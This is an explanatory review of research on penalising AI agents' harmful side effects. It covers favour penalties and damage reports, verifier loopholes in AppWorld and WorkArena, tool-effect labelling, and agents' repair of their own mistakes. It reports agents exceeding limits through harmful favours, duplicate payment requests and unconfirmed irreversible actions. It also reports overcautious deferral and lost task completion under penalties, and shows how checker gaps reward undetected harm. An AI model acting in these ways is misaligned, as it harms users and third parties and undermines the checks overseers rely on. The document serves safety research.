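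The penalty experiment used 20 runs of ten trap tasks with the model GPT-6-Luna. Agents normally earned 10 points for each test they passed on their own task. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw a running record of their losses.

Two other groups had no penalty but received a report on the damage before the next task. The basic report listed the failed tests and the files that would fix them if restored. The causal report also identified the exact item in the file that had caused the failure, which the software found by restoring that item alone and rerunning the test.

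| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Basic report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Causal report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

(The fourth column is the product of the two before it.)

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also reduced useful help. In one case, an owner made a safe change when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it said only that it had no objection and left the change to the absent reviewer. In other cases, the penalty led agents to find a safer way to help.

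The causal report reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, and requesters completed 13 percentage points more of their tasks. It is less clear that tracing the exact cause helped. Favours were harmful in 34 of 141 cases with the penalty, 42 of 165 with the basic report and 36 of 174 with the causal report, and chance could explain differences this small.

This result comes from one model, and models differ in how often they do harm. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on trap tasks did harm, compared with up to 75% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. A penalty would do little to reduce harm from models that already look for safe alternatives.

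Changing the working arrangements affected favours more than the penalty did. Favours stopped when a rule limited agents to edits their own task needed, but the requester then failed every task. In a smaller test, an always-available reviewer also eliminated favours, and requesters completed 93% of their tasks instead of 54%. If a team can give agents a safe way to get help, that is probably better than penalising favours.

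### A penalty covers only the harm that a checker detects

Choudhury and colleagues could apply their penalty because they had written tests for the absent teams' software, but the automatic checks that grade agents on other benchmarks often have gaps. A correct run should make the requested change, which software engineers call the *postcondition*, and leave everything else alone, which they call the *frame condition*.

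*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined the checks of two benchmarks by adding mistakes to correct runs by hand. In one task in AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, the agent requests money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. If it sends the last request twice, a coworker gets a duplicate, but the run still passes. Abrich repeated the last action in 16 types of task. This made an extra change in five of them, and the tests missed it in two. The same tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left out work or entered a wrong value.

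WorkArena tests agents on office forms in a web browser. Its check passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field. A script on the page is supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record before the check runs.

Abrich chose these mistakes after reading the checkers' code, so the counts show that gaps exist but not how common they are. But agents do make such mistakes on their own. In AppWorld's published data, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same request twice. All 29 failed, some because their tasks had a test that counted the requests.

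The gaps matter for training because developers also use these checks to calculate rewards. Suppose an agent's reward is

$$R = T - \lambda \hat{H}$$

where T is the task score, Ĥ is the harm that the checker detects and λ is the penalty weight. If the checker misses the duplicate, Ĥ is zero and the reward is the same whether λ is 1 or 1,000. Three published training methods use AppWorld's test results as rewards and appear to train on the dinner task, so they would give the duplicate full reward.

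A penalty can also shift harm to places the checker doesn't cover. Suppose a careful method earns 0.9 because it is slow. Two careless methods each earn 1, but one does 0.5 of harm that the checker detects, while the other does harm that the checker misses. Without a penalty, the agent has no preference between the careless methods, but any positive penalty weight makes it prefer the one with undetected harm.

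Abrich closed the gap in the dinner task with one test that requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. The repaired tests for the two faulty task types rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. A more general solution would compare the entire final state with the expected result, and Abrich suggests subtracting any difference from the reward. This would be an impact measure with the correct run as its baseline. It would have to ignore details that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several correct outcomes. Abrich didn't train an agent this way.

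A language model can also judge the whole run. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses such a judge to calculate the training reward, so an unsafe step can lower the reward even when the final answer looks fine. But judges miss a lot too. Abrich cites a test on 232 runs with bad side effects, in which the best judge identified the type of mistake in only 24.1%.

### Training agents on what their tools do

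Writing a separate check for every task takes a lot of work. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych label the tools instead. Each label gives the tool's effect (none, reading, a correctable change or an irreversible one), whether repeating the call has a further effect, and which data the tool reads and changes. They judge irreversibility by an action's consequences. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, because someone may have read it.

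With these labels, a program can replay any run and check it against three rules without a human judge. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat an action such as a payment, and must read data before changing it.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on correct runs in a simulated office. They then continued training one version on more correct runs and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a good and a bad action at the same point and makes the good one relatively more likely. Like a penalty, DPO discourages specific actions, though it doesn't subtract anything from a reward.

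| Test | Before training | Correct runs only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| Harder office tasks completed | 52% | 81% | 79% |
| Rule violations per harder task | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Tasks completed in an unfamiliar online shop | 74% | 84% | 67% |
| Unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop (547 tasks) | 7 | 24 | 5 |

Training on correct runs almost eliminated violations with familiar tools. In the shop, the trained model completed more tasks but made over three times as many unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds as before training. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Its input had not included the labels, but adding them to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names reduced the unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19.

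In the shop, DPO reduced unconfirmed irreversible actions from 24 to 5, so Kovalenko and Redchych's conclusion that the bad examples added nothing is too strong there. But the model also completed 17 percentage points fewer tasks, much like an agent whose penalty weight is too high. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that, in reinforcement learning, strong penalties on tool use early in training can similarly teach an agent to avoid tools altogether.

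### Can the harm be named in advance?

The hand-set penalty from Oralytics carries over fairly easily to software agents if someone can name the harmful action. A designer can penalise every unconfirmed payment, just as Oralytics penalised prompts at a high dosage.

When nobody can list the harms, it may be easier to list what is allowed, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does. Such a list would have ruled out the homicide tip on the police form, because nobody would have included it. However, someone has to write a list for each task, and people disagree about the limits. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 possible changes, and the majority matched the benchmark on 72 of them, but they had no majority on some others.

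An agent can also ask the user for confirmation when it is unsure. Instructing three models to do this reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals they met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The requests could also burden users again, and people who get too many may approve them without reading.

General impact measures are easier to use on software than on the physical world in one respect, because a designer can copy a database before the agent starts and compare the copy with the database afterwards. The starting state is a reasonable baseline in a test environment where nobody else is working, but in a live system it would penalise the agent for other people's changes, as it did in the example of sushi on a conveyor belt.

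### Can someone restore the earlier state?

Measures such as relative reachability penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach earlier states. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied whether agents use that ability. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, restored the software to the moment after each one, and had 12 models continue. They had found a working fix for 57 of the mistakes and proved that 15 were impossible to fix, but didn't know whether the other 57 could be fixed.

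The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, repaired the mistake and finished the task properly in 16% of its runs, and in 27% when it was given a repair plan. Twelve of the 57 mistakes with a known fix were never corrected by any model. On AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original mistake in place.

A penalty based only on reachability would be too low for many mistakes. If an agent submits a duplicate payment request that it could cancel, it loses little or no ability to return to the earlier state, but the duplicate will probably remain. A designer could add a penalty for damage that remains at the end of the run.

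Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or where it was, hardly changed how often they corrected it. Feedback worked better in the favours study, but there the software reset the code after every task, so the agents only had to avoid repeating the harm, not repair it. Feedback after the event also comes too late to fix some mistakes. In all nine cases where Dokme and colleagues could establish exactly when a fix became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself.

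### Does the harm arrive before the episode ends?

These studies test for harm during a run or as soon as a task ends, but real harm can take longer to appear. The false police tip dates from 18 July, and Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A training episode lasting minutes or hours would have ended long before the tip was detected and reported.

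Harm that appears after an episode ends doesn't affect the reward, however little the agent discounts the future. The agent is then like a one-step learner whose single step is the whole episode. The Oralytics approach suits this case because it applies the cost when the agent acts, but it still requires an estimate of the eventual harm from each kind of action. For an agent whose frequent messages gradually lead colleagues to ignore it, making that estimate would take a long experiment like Google's on ads blindness, and none of these studies ran one.
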